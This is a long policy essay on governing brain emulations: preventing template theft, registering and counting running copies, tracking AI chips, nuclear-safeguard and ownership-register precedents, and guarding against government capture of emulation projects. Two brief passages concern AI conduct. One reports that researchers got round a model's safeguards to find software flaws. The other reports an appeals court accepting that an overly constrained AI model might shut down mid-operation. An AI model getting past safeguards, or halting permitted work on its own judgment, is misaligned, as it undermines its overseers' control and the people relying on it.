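Most security systems are designed to recover from a theft by replacing what was stolen. ICANN switched to a new root key on 11 October 2026 and plans to revoke the old one in January 2027, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. There were reports of problems on a few systems, but the change went ahead as planned. Once computers stop trusting the old key, a thief can do little with it.

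If a brain template leaks, the thief's copy will still work even if the custodian changes the key, replaces all five holders and moves the original to a better vault. The custodian's legal duties also do not bind a thief in another country. Hanson expects the theft of minds to provoke great moral outrage and thinks people will have many ways to prevent it, but prevention has to succeed every year. If a template has a 1 per cent chance of leaking each year, it has about a 39 per cent chance of leaking within 50 years and a 63 per cent chance within a century. Keeping the risk below 5 per cent for a century would require an annual chance of about one in 2,000 or less.

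A thief might also take an encrypted template and wait for someone to break the encryption. Custodians could guard against this by applying Shamir's scheme to the whole template instead of just its key. Two stolen shares would then reveal nothing, however much computers or mathematics improved. Each share would be as large as the template, about two petabytes, and storing five would cost roughly $2.5 million a year, which is cheap for a file that may need protection for a century.

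Splitting protects a template only until somebody runs it, because the host needs the complete version. The safest policy is to release as few templates as possible and to keep the ones awaiting better technology in pieces. After a leak, the only remaining option is to find the computers running stolen copies and stop anyone from starting more.

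## Whether running copies can be counted

Inspectors looking for stolen copies first need to know which copies are lawful. A public registry of emulations would give them a list to check against. Nobody has built one, but it would need at least these entries:

| Entry | What people would use it for |
|---|---|
| Template | Adding up one person's copies across all hosts |
| Number of copies, running and paused | Enforcing copying limits and sharing out votes and taxes |
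| Host and site | Sending inspectors to the right building |
| Speed | Knowing how much work the copies can do, and how long a month is for them |
| Purpose | Noticing copies that guard or audit their own supervisors |
| Who may stop them | Knowing who holds the power of life and death |

The host would file an entry before starting each copy, and the licensor would separately file a list of the copies it had permitted. Short-lived copies would create a lot of paperwork. Hanson expects copies made for a single working day or less to do most of the work in an emulation economy, with many tasks taking an hour. A host that ran 1,000 machines on one-hour tasks around the clock would start 24,000 copies a day, so a daily total of running time for each template would be more practical than an entry for each copy.

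Emulated people would have their own reasons to want a registry. Hanson thinks they will want reliable records of their copying history. Anyone who could read every entry for their own template might also notice a copy made without their consent.

### What depends on the count

A limit on copies per person works only if somebody adds up the copies across all hosts. If the limit is 1,000, each of 50 hosts could run 100 copies of the same person and stay well under it, even though the total would be 5,000.

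A host could invent copies to claim public payments, or hide copies to avoid a levy. Hidden copies are much harder to detect than invented ones, which inspectors can catch fairly easily by asking to speak in private to copies chosen at random from the host's list.

The count could also give early warning of a takeover. A legislature could require an inquiry whenever one template accounts for more than, say, 5 per cent of all running copies, or whenever a ministry's copies double within a month. Reports would have to be frequent, because the six officials who started forty copies over a weekend would have finished long before a quarterly report was due.

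Votes are the hardest case. Hanson thinks that one vote per emulation works badly, and that his alternative, weighting votes by speed, needs intrusive monitoring. Under speed weighting, one emulation running at five times human speed would have five votes, the same total as five copies running at human speed, so a clan could gain votes only by paying for more computing.

Weighting votes by running speed has two serious drawbacks. It gives the most votes to whoever can afford the most hardware. In Hanson's economy, where emulations typically run a thousand times faster than humans, a single emulation would outvote 999 ordinary people. It also gives hosts power over votes, because a host could halve a critic's vote by running the critic at half speed. Somebody would therefore have to check how fast every emulation is running.

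*Ideas wanted*, a forum post, asked how democracy could survive when people can be copied. One commenter argued that giving each copy a vote would heavily restrict lawful copying, and that the alternative was a huge majority of copies without votes. Another rule would split a person's vote each time they copied themselves, so that after ten rounds of doubling, 1,024 copies would each have 1/1,024 of a vote. The total number of votes would not grow, but a host that copied someone without permission would dilute that person's vote, and the registry would have to record every copy's lineage.

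The easiest voting rule to check gives each scanned person one vote, cast as most of that person's copies wish. This rule also suits a custodian's elections. Copies in the minority would go unrepresented, and each clan (all the copies of one person) would still have to count its own members honestly. But a clan that hid a thousand extra copies would gain nothing at the national level, which matters a great deal if nobody can trust the count.

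### How many copies could be hidden

Auditors cannot count copies that a host conceals, but they can calculate how many there could be. Every running emulation needs a minimum amount of computing, so

undeclared copies ≤ undeclared computing ÷ the least computing that one emulation needs.

If the world has 40 million H100-equivalents and 1 per cent go undetected, 400,000 chips are undeclared. If each emulation needs 20,000 chips, these could run at most 20 emulations. The next table shows how this limit changes if the undetected share is higher or lower, or if engineers simplify emulations.

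| Share undetected | 20,000 chips each | 2,000 chips each | 200 chips each | 20 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 5% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Twenty hidden copies could do real harm in the right posts but could not replace a civil service, whereas 20,000 might be able to. Once an emulation needs only 20 chips, inspectors would have to account for all but one chip in 100,000 to limit the number of hidden copies to 20.

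A cautious auditor would also use the lowest credible estimate of how many chips an emulation needs, currently 10,000, which raises the limit from 20 copies to 40. If a project secretly found a way to run an emulation on fewer chips, the published limit would be too low and no one outside the project would know. The registry would therefore need its own researchers to keep testing how few chips an emulation can run on.

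The limit also weakens as the world's stock of chips grows. According to *AI chips*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate for three years, 1 per cent of it would be 6.25 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 310 emulations even if the software did not improve.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents can understate how many emulations they could hold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit calculations they can do per second, but an emulation mostly needs memory. A chip with twice the speed of an H100 and four times its memory would count as two H100-equivalents but hold as much emulation data as four H100s, so auditors should also count gigabytes of memory.

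The calculation also assumes that declared computers do what their owners say. A data centre with 100,000 chips could report that all of them run chatbots while 20,000 run an emulated person. If inspectors could not confirm what 10 per cent of the declared chips were doing, those chips could run about 200 further emulations, ten times as many as the undeclared chips could.

### Speed and paused copies

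A host running 20 copies at five times human speed gets as much done as one running 100 copies at human speed. The registry should therefore record how much time each template's copies have lived through, as well as how many there are.

Slow copies are harder to count. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. If he is right, a copy needs no minimum amount of computing power, and hardware that runs 20 copies at full speed could run 1,000 at a fiftieth of that speed. Current estimates contradict him for slow emulations, which need as much memory as fast ones. But a very slow emulation might run in ordinary server memory, which counts of AI chips leave out. Such copies would be of little use as workers or guards, but they would still be people held in secret.

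Paused copies need no computing, so the limit applies only to copies running at the same time. A host with enough hidden machines to run 20 copies at once could rotate through hundreds. More worryingly, a captor could store one stolen template and wait for a chance to seize somebody else's lawful data centre. If loading a person takes about 50 minutes, as on the fastest storage today, a data centre with two million chips could go from running none of the captor's copies to running 100 within an hour or so. Early warning therefore depends on knowing where the templates are and who could quickly take over large computers, because a count of the copies running last week would not reveal this threat.

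### What inspectors could find today

Research on monitoring the world's computing has advanced because governments want to enforce export controls and some people want treaties on AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides the work into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding undeclared existing chips, and ensuring that declared chips are not misused. They conclude that as the amount of computing that matters shrinks, finding undeclared chips will be the first task to become impossible.

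No worldwide registry of AI chips exists. The best substitute is Epoch AI's estimates, which rely on company accounts, analysts and the press. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a total of 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million went to China, and 3.36 million went to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

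The assumption that only 1 per cent of chips would go undetected looks optimistic. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had double-counted about a million of Oracle's H100-equivalents, around 5 per cent of its world total. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these. The median would be enough to run 33 emulations if the chips were all in one place, but smugglers presumably sold them to many buyers.

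New chips should be easier to track than old ones. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that TSMC manufactures nearly all of them and that three companies make most of the fast memory they use. Emulations need memory most, so those three companies' factories would be a good place to start a registry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that companies document every transfer and storage of components, and that inspectors visit the factories and audit their stock. According to Epoch AI, five American companies held 71 per cent of AI computing at the end of 2025, so a few declarations would cover most of it, though those companies would also be among the most likely to attempt capture.

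A location check measures how long a chip takes to return a signed reply to a message from a trusted server. A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond and has to travel both ways, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer. The check cannot show which building the chip is in or what it is running.

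*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the most robust and feasible method is to use these timing checks and follow up suspicious results with physical visits. It recommends that an independent body run the servers. CSET also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention, and expects them mainly to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs.

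Companies have begun to use such checks. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 Nvidia announced that newer cloud companies outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies chips' identity and location for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also send inspectors, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a per cent of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate for late 2025.

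The American Chip Security Act would require location checks, but Congress had not passed it by mid-November. The chip industry's association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the company could carry out such checks. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later suggests that Foster had understood them correctly.

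Larger hidden sites are easier to find. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. In one test on satellite images, software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with nothing unusual on the outside.

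An emulation that needs 20,000 chips working closely together is large enough for satellites to find unless its owner tries to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, the largest of which could hold five emulations. If an emulation needed only 20 chips, one shipping container could hold five. Satellites would then be useless, and inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informers and the registration of every new chip.

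Inspectors can check more from inside a declared data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using cameras to show whether anyone removes or tampers with chips, and checking the building against its plans for hidden rooms. A draft treaty on AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require continuous checks on how owners use their chips, and would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. If those chips were running emulations, the host would first have to save everyone on the machine, as before any other shutdown.

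Most of these methods remain untested against a determined cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how rival states would check each other's enforcement, and they list chip misuse as only partly solved. The proposals they review are designed to detect forbidden AI training. Nobody has shown that an inspector could distinguish an emulation from a large chatbot service by its electricity use or network traffic. This may be possible because an emulation's chips exchange results every tenth of a millisecond without a break, but a host could try to disguise the pattern.

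### How nuclear inspectors live with error

Nuclear inspectors have worked with an imperfect count for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets a "significant quantity" for each material, roughly the amount that could make a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For each plant, accountants take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what they can measure. They call the difference "material unaccounted for".

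The difference is almost never zero, because some material sticks to pipes and no instrument is exact. A reprocessing plant the size of Rokkasho in Japan would separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. The usual standard for measurement error at such plants is 1 per cent, or 80 kilograms, which is ten significant quantities. For accountants to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft, with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the loss would have to be about 3.3 times the error, or 264 kilograms, enough for 33 bombs. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its older plant at Tokai was 206 kilograms short after 25 years of operation. Officials later explained most of the gap, and nobody found evidence of theft.

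If inspectors missed 1 per cent of the world's chips, they would miss up to 20 emulations, so the two errors are similar in size. Nuclear inspectors manage by supplementing the accounts with seals, cameras and surprise visits, and by drawing up accounts more than once a year. Emulation inspectors could do the same.

But emulations are harder to account for than plutonium. A kilogram of plutonium that leaves one store must turn up in another, whereas someone can copy a template and leave the original untouched. The accounts would therefore have to track the chips, which can't be copied like files. Better software could also cut the significant quantity of computing a thousandfold, while physics keeps the significant quantity of plutonium roughly constant.

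The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, because turning it into a weapon takes weeks. A host can start a copy of an emulation in under an hour, so only continuous monitoring would be fast enough.

Until 1991, while inspectors regularly verified the nuclear material that Iraq declared, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly at a site the inspectors visited. Governments responded in 1997 with an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to places a state has not declared. A registry treaty should include such access from the start.

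### What happened to registers of company owners

A registry also has to survive politically. Registers of company owners are a useful precedent because they too are meant to reveal who is really in control, and three of them have run into very different problems.

In 2016 Britain began requiring companies to name the people who control them, meaning anyone who holds more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes or has control in some other way. Anyone can search the register for free. For years the registrar, Companies House, published whatever companies sent in, with hardly any checks. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness analysed the data and found about 4,000 owners listed as under two years old. A 2023 law gave the registrar power to question and reject filings, and compulsory identity checks began in November 2025.

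In 2018 the European Union ordered its members to open similar registers to the public. The European Court of Justice struck that requirement down in November 2022, in two cases from Luxembourg. It held that public access seriously interfered with privacy and went further than fighting money laundering required. One owner had argued that publication exposed him and his family to kidnapping and extortion. Several countries closed their registers to the public soon afterwards. The court accepted that journalists and campaigners working on money laundering have a legitimate interest in seeing the data, and a 2024 directive gives them a way to get access.

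In 2021 the US Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and in January 2024 the Treasury began collecting the names for official use only. The law was to cover some 32 million companies. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies registered to do business there. It did so under its power to grant exemptions, without Congress repealing the law.

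An emulation registry could fail in all of these ways. If it published hosts' entries unchecked, a faction could register its forty guards as medical research, so inspectors would need the power to check entries from the first day. If it published everything, a court might close it, with better reason than in 2022, since an entry could lead a kidnapper to the hundred drives that store a person. The American case is a reason to put the main duties in a statute or treaty and to bar ministries from granting exemptions, especially to themselves.

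### Keeping the registry from becoming a list of targets

The worst danger comes from governments. Dutch municipalities kept careful population records that included each person's religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used those records to find Jews, and they and their collaborators murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the country. In March 1943 a resistance group set fire to the Amsterdam registry, but most of the cards survived.

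A complete emulation registry would be even more useful to such a regime because it would list where every template was, who was running and who could stop them. A new government could seize its critics' saved states in one night, then restart the critics and question them for as long as it liked.

To protect sensitive entries, the host could encrypt each one and publish only its fingerprint, so that nobody can alter the entry unnoticed. The host must first mix a long random number into the entry, or an official could calculate the fingerprint of every likely entry and look for a match. Key holders in several countries would each have part of the key and open an entry only on a court's order.

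Auditors can also learn totals without seeing the entries behind them. Suppose three hosts run 12, 7 and 20 copies of Ana, and the law limits her to 50. Each host splits its number into three random-looking parts that add up to it once everyone ignores the hundreds. It gives one part to each of three auditors:

| | Auditor 1 | Auditor 2 | Auditor 3 | Host's real number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host A | 45 | 80 | 87 | 12 |
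| Host B | 63 | 18 | 26 | 7 |
| Host C | 9 | 51 | 60 | 20 |
| Total, ignoring hundreds | 17 | 49 | 73 | 39 |

The auditors publish 17, 49 and 73, which add up to 139. Dropping the hundreds leaves 39, so everybody can see that Ana is within her limit. No auditor knows how many copies any host has, and even two auditors could not work it out by combining their parts. All three together could, so they should answer to different governments. For larger numbers, the hosts would use the same method with a cut-off above 100.

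Publishing only a total could still expose Ana if she were a dissident with a single copy, because a total of one would confirm that she is running somewhere. Publishing only whether a person is over the limit would be safer. The method also cannot stop a host from lying about how many copies it runs, so inspectors would still have to visit some hosts at random.

Hanson suggests that emulated police could study private information and report only violations of the law. Such an inspector could read a host's full records under the same rules as Shulman's joint teams, on hardware that neither the host nor the government controlled. At $40,000 an hour, a day's visit would cost about $1 million, so for now human inspectors would be far cheaper.

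Outsiders can't find mistakes in sealed entries. They found the infant owners in the British register because anyone could download the data. It would be reasonable to publish each host's total copies and computing, broken down by purpose, and to seal the names and the location of templates. Each scanned person and each copy could read the sealed entries for their own template. If a host controlled what its copies saw, a trusted outsider would have to read the entries for them.

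Sealing the registry gives the least protection to people whose host is within the hostile government's reach. Officials who can enter the data centre do not need the registry to find out who is running there. Sealing protects templates and copies abroad much better, because the officials would first have to learn which country to ask.

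## Whether any design survives a state that wants control

Every legal design for governing emulation relies on a state to enforce it. Courts hold trustees to their duties, police keep intruders out of data centres, and inspectors have legal authority to enter a host's building. If the government wants the templates, it may use the same courts, police and laws to take them.

One minister or a few officials, acting alone, can use the government's legal powers for their own purposes, and a host that receives a valid order may be unable to tell whose purposes the order serves.

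### How the United States ended the atomic partnership

The closest precedent for a host country taking over a joint project is the wartime work on the atomic bomb. Britain was ahead at first. In July 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years. President Roosevelt proposed a joint effort that October, but Churchill did not reply until December, and the two programmes stayed separate. By 1943 the American programme was far larger, and Britain joined it as the junior partner.

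Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anybody else or passing on information. The text, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), calls duplicating large plants on both sides of the Atlantic an "improvident use of war resources", so they were all in the United States. Because the Americans were paying for most of the work, Britain also let the president set the terms on which it could profit from atomic energy after the war. Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, quotes this clause.

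On paper, Britain had a real say over the atomic bomb. At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after the war "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", according to the text published by the U.S. State Department. In July 1945, Britain formally consented to the use of the bomb against Japan.

Both documents were secret. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, the American officials responsible had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park memorandum, and the secretary of war had to ask Britain for a photocopy. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement when they passed the McMahon Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act put atomic energy under a civilian commission and stopped the United States from sharing technical information with other countries, including Britain.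 The plants were already on American soil, so the United States did not need to seize anything. In January 1948 a new arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement. Britain gave up its right to be consulted about using the bomb, in return for limited information.

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb, and tested one in October 1952. It could do so partly because of what its scientists had learned on the American project. The British hoped the test would restore the partnership, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb the following month and was still years ahead. Britain tested a working hydrogen bomb design in November 1957, and in July 1958 the two countries agreed to share nuclear technology again, almost 12 years after the McMahon Act had ended the sharing. Britain's own capability was only part of the reason, because the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957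 had also made the Americans keener to work with allies.

A partner that keeps its own capability can therefore recover some bargaining power, but Britain's recovery was slow because it had no plants. An emulation partner could do better by keeping a copy of the neuron model, some encrypted templates and 20,000 chips in its own country. It could then keep running one emulation if the host country cut it off, but could not scan anyone new.

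Emulation would make one part of Britain's recovery harder to repeat. British scientists could leave Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, and go home, but emulated specialists running on a host country's computers could not. Even if the host sent copies home, it could keep the originals working.

The secrecy was also a mistake that a new treaty could avoid. If legislatures ratified the new treaty in public, nobody could lose the only copy or claim not to know about it. But under American law a later statute overrides an earlier treaty, so Congress could still end the partnership.

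### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its two most advanced AI models, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

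The government was responding to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same flaws. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the government probably relied on a 2018 law that lets the department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Officials had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad.

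The two sides settled the matter by negotiation. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Access returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the reported technique. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, dedicated research teams and a large allocation of computing power.

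Ten days before the June order against Anthropic, the president signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. An article in Just Security predicted that the courts would immediately thwart a permit system with no plausible basis in law. That prediction remains largely untested, because the order against Anthropic probably had a statute behind it and Anthropic chose to negotiate. Two weeks after that order, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and waited until July for approval to release it widely.

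Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner makes the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Once the government had acted against one company, the others had good reason to treat its requests as orders, even though no single step had created a licence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June. OpenAI's chief executive called the limited launch "bad news", which also suggests that the company did not feel free to refuse.

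An emulation project would be easier to control this way than the AI industry, because it would have one scanning plant and few hosts. An order that kept foreign nationals away from the neuron model could also shut out every foreign trustee, inspector and key holder, even if it didn't mention governance. If officials counted a copy of a French woman as French, the order might bar the host from running her.

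### Other powers of compulsion

Governments can also command production, take property and impose silence.

The Defense Production Act, an American law from the Korean War, gives the president two main powers over companies. The first is to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, which agencies do routinely. The second is to make a company accept a contract and to control how it distributes its goods and services. Presidents have rarely used this second power to allocate goods since the 1950s. Congress has to renew the act periodically, and as of early 2026 it was due to expire that September.

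In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes between a demand for the existing model without the contractual limits and a demand for a model retrained to remove its safeguards. Rozenshtein thinks the law may slightly favor the government on the first. The retrained model looks more like a new product, and the act does not clearly let the government make a company build one.

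In an emulation project, the first kind of demand would be to lift a licence's limit of 20 copies. The second would be to alter a copy so that it stopped objecting to its work. If courts followed Rozenshtein's reasoning, the government could get extra copies more easily than altered ones, and extra copies may be all a captor needs.

Governments can also requisition property. In April 1952 Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress, and he returned them. If Congress does authorise a seizure, the Constitution requires fair compensation, but the money would go to whoever owned the templates, not to the people the templates were copied from. A frightened legislature can act quickly. On 22 May 1940 the British Parliament passed an act in one day that let the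 government demand anybody's services or property.

A secrecy order lets owners keep an invention but forbids them to disclose it. The American patent office can impose one for a year if a defence agency considers disclosure dangerous, and can renew it. Atomic energy law goes further and treats some information as secret from the moment somebody produces it. In March 1979 the government used that law to persuade a judge to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had compiled from public sources. The government dropped the case in September after similar material appeared elsewhere.

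The main limit on secrecy orders in the United States is the constitutional protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether the numbers that make up an AI model count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections anyway. The question of what counts as speech would also arise for a neuron model.

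### What might hold a government back

Anthropic's foreign customers lost access even though the computers serving them were spread across several countries, because the company's managers were within the American government's reach. LBC reports that the company asked Amazon's cloud division to cut off "all users in all regions". Foreign sites would protect emulations only if a separate organisation ran them under another country's law and could refuse the original operator's instructions. Even then, that organisation would probably need American chips, and American export rules can cover foreign products made with American technology.

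Key holders abroad are better protection, at least for stored templates. If no country has enough of them to unlock a template, officials who seize the local key shares cannot unlock it either. They could still copy anyone already running on a host they raided, or pressure a foreign holder's relatives.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of AI models once they publish them, so export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. For emulation, those chokepoints would be the scanning plant and the supply of chips. A government that could not recall templates from abroad could still prevent new scans and stop foreign hosts from expanding.

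The design with the best historical evidence is one that lets each partner continue alone. It may also deter a takeover, because the host country gains less by expelling a partner that can carry on without it. But Britain ended up with its own bomb rather than a share in the American one, and a similar split in brain emulation would leave two rival projects.

Courts have had mixed success. In March 2026 the Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the company challenged both designations:

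- In August a judge in San Francisco struck one down. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called it unlawful retaliation and found no meaningful threat to national security.
- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that an overly constrained AI model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail.

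A court could apply the second argument to emulated soldiers who were free to refuse orders. Anthropic says the designations cost it billions of dollars in business while it waited five or six months for these rulings. A company may survive that, but a person the government had paused or copied would need help much sooner.

Publicity requires somebody who is free to speak. Anthropic announced the June order on the day it arrived, but a project under a secrecy order could not do the same. Governments can also keep their own rules secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework for reviewing AI models. A foreign auditor could publish a daily count of how many copies each host is running. If officials shut the auditor out, the count would stop appearing,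 and outsiders would know to ask why.

Staff can refuse to cooperate. In March 1920 rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and declared a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, head of the German government. Civil servants ignored his orders, workers held a general strike, and he gave up after four days. An early emulation project would depend just as much on its staff, since fewer than 500 people know how to do the work. But an order like the one in June could exclude all the foreigners among them at once.

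Copies would eventually remove this restraint. Suppose a government wanted to replace 100,000 disobedient officials, and each copy could do the work of ten. Running the 10,000 copies it needed would cost $3.5 trillion a year at present prices and take far more chips than the world can supply. If computing became 10,000 times cheaper, the copies would cost $350 million a year, so a government could wait for prices to fall and then replace its human staff.

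### Whether a court could act in time

Police can enter a data centre in minutes and engineers can load a template in about an hour, so a government could finish seizing it before a judge had read the first document, whether or not the emulations are fast. The faster the emulations run, the more they can do for the captor while the court deliberates. The table converts some real delays, and an emergency hearing after three days, into the time an emulation would experience.

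| Delay | Calendar time | At 5 times human speed | At 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency court order | 3 days | 15 days | 8 years |
| June order until Anthropic's models returned | 19 days | 3 months | 52 years |
| Steel seizure until the Supreme Court's ruling | 55 days | 9 months | 150 years |
| Pentagon designation until the appeal ruling | about 6 months | 2.5 years | 500 years |

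Hanson considers a thousand times human speed typical of a mature emulation economy. At that speed, the captor's copies would have about eight years to prepare for an emergency hearing three days away, so no human court could restrain them.

The first emulations would probably run at no more than about five times human speed. If six officials started forty copies and a judge intervened three days later, each copy would have experienced 15 days, for a total of 600. The copies could write a lot of software in that time, or search for weaknesses in other hosts' computers, but they could not replace an army. Running them for three days would also take 800,000 chips and about $115 million, which would be hard to hide. Courts could therefore still help in the early years, provided they can act within days and officials obey them.

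Purpose-built hardware might raise that speed limit. If copies ran at a thousand times human speed, a judge would have to act within 22 minutes to hold them to the same 15 days. Protection would then have to be in place before the seizure. For example, foreign key holders could agree to wait at least 30 days after a government's request before unlocking a stored template. That would give courts and journalists some time, but it would not stop officials from copying people already running.

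### When a democratic state should take control

A 30-day wait could be disastrous if the government was right. A company with thousands of loyal copies might be trying to take over the country, and only a state could force it to stop. Copies enslaved by their host would also need somebody with the power to enter the building. Unlike most company founders and foundation trustees, an elected government answers to voters.

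Even critics of the June order accept part of this argument. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. The Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models. It wants mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

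These are good arguments for letting a government stop or inspect a host. They are much weaker arguments for letting it run the templates itself, because running them would give it a workforce, which it does not get by only forbidding new copies. The table shows how to distinguish lawful control from capture, with the June order for comparison.

| Question | Lawful control | Capture | June 2026 order |
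|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the conditions? | The legislature, in advance | Officials, as they go along | Officials, probably using an older export law |
| Who can read the order? | The public, or at least judges and legislators | Only those who must obey it | The government did not publish it |
| Who can overturn it? | A court that can act in time | Nobody outside the government | Possibly a court, but the company negotiated |
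| When does it end? | On a fixed date, unless the legislature renews it | When the officials choose | When officials lifted it, after 18 days |
| What may the government do? | Stop and inspect | Run the templates for its own purposes | Restrict access |

The June order did badly on the first three questions, but it was not capture, because other companies kept their models running and the government did not take over Anthropic's. However, outsiders could not judge the government's motives. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that officials had no formal tests or agreed thresholds, and that nobody could easily tell a safety measure from an attack on a company officials disliked. With emulation, the public would have to make that judgement while the government might be acquiring copies of its own supporters.

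The number of people who must agree also matters. If an emergency law lets one minister send a secret letter, a faction needs to control only that minister. The law could instead require a judge's approval and notice to opposition leaders in the legislature within a day. This would slow an honest government a little, but a faction would have to win over people it did not appoint.

Truman could return the steel mills he had seized when he lost in court, but a government that had started 500 copies during an emergency could not undo that, because each copy would be a person with a claim to go on running. Emergency powers should therefore allow officials to block new copies, inspect hosts and move people out of a dangerous host, but not to start any copies.
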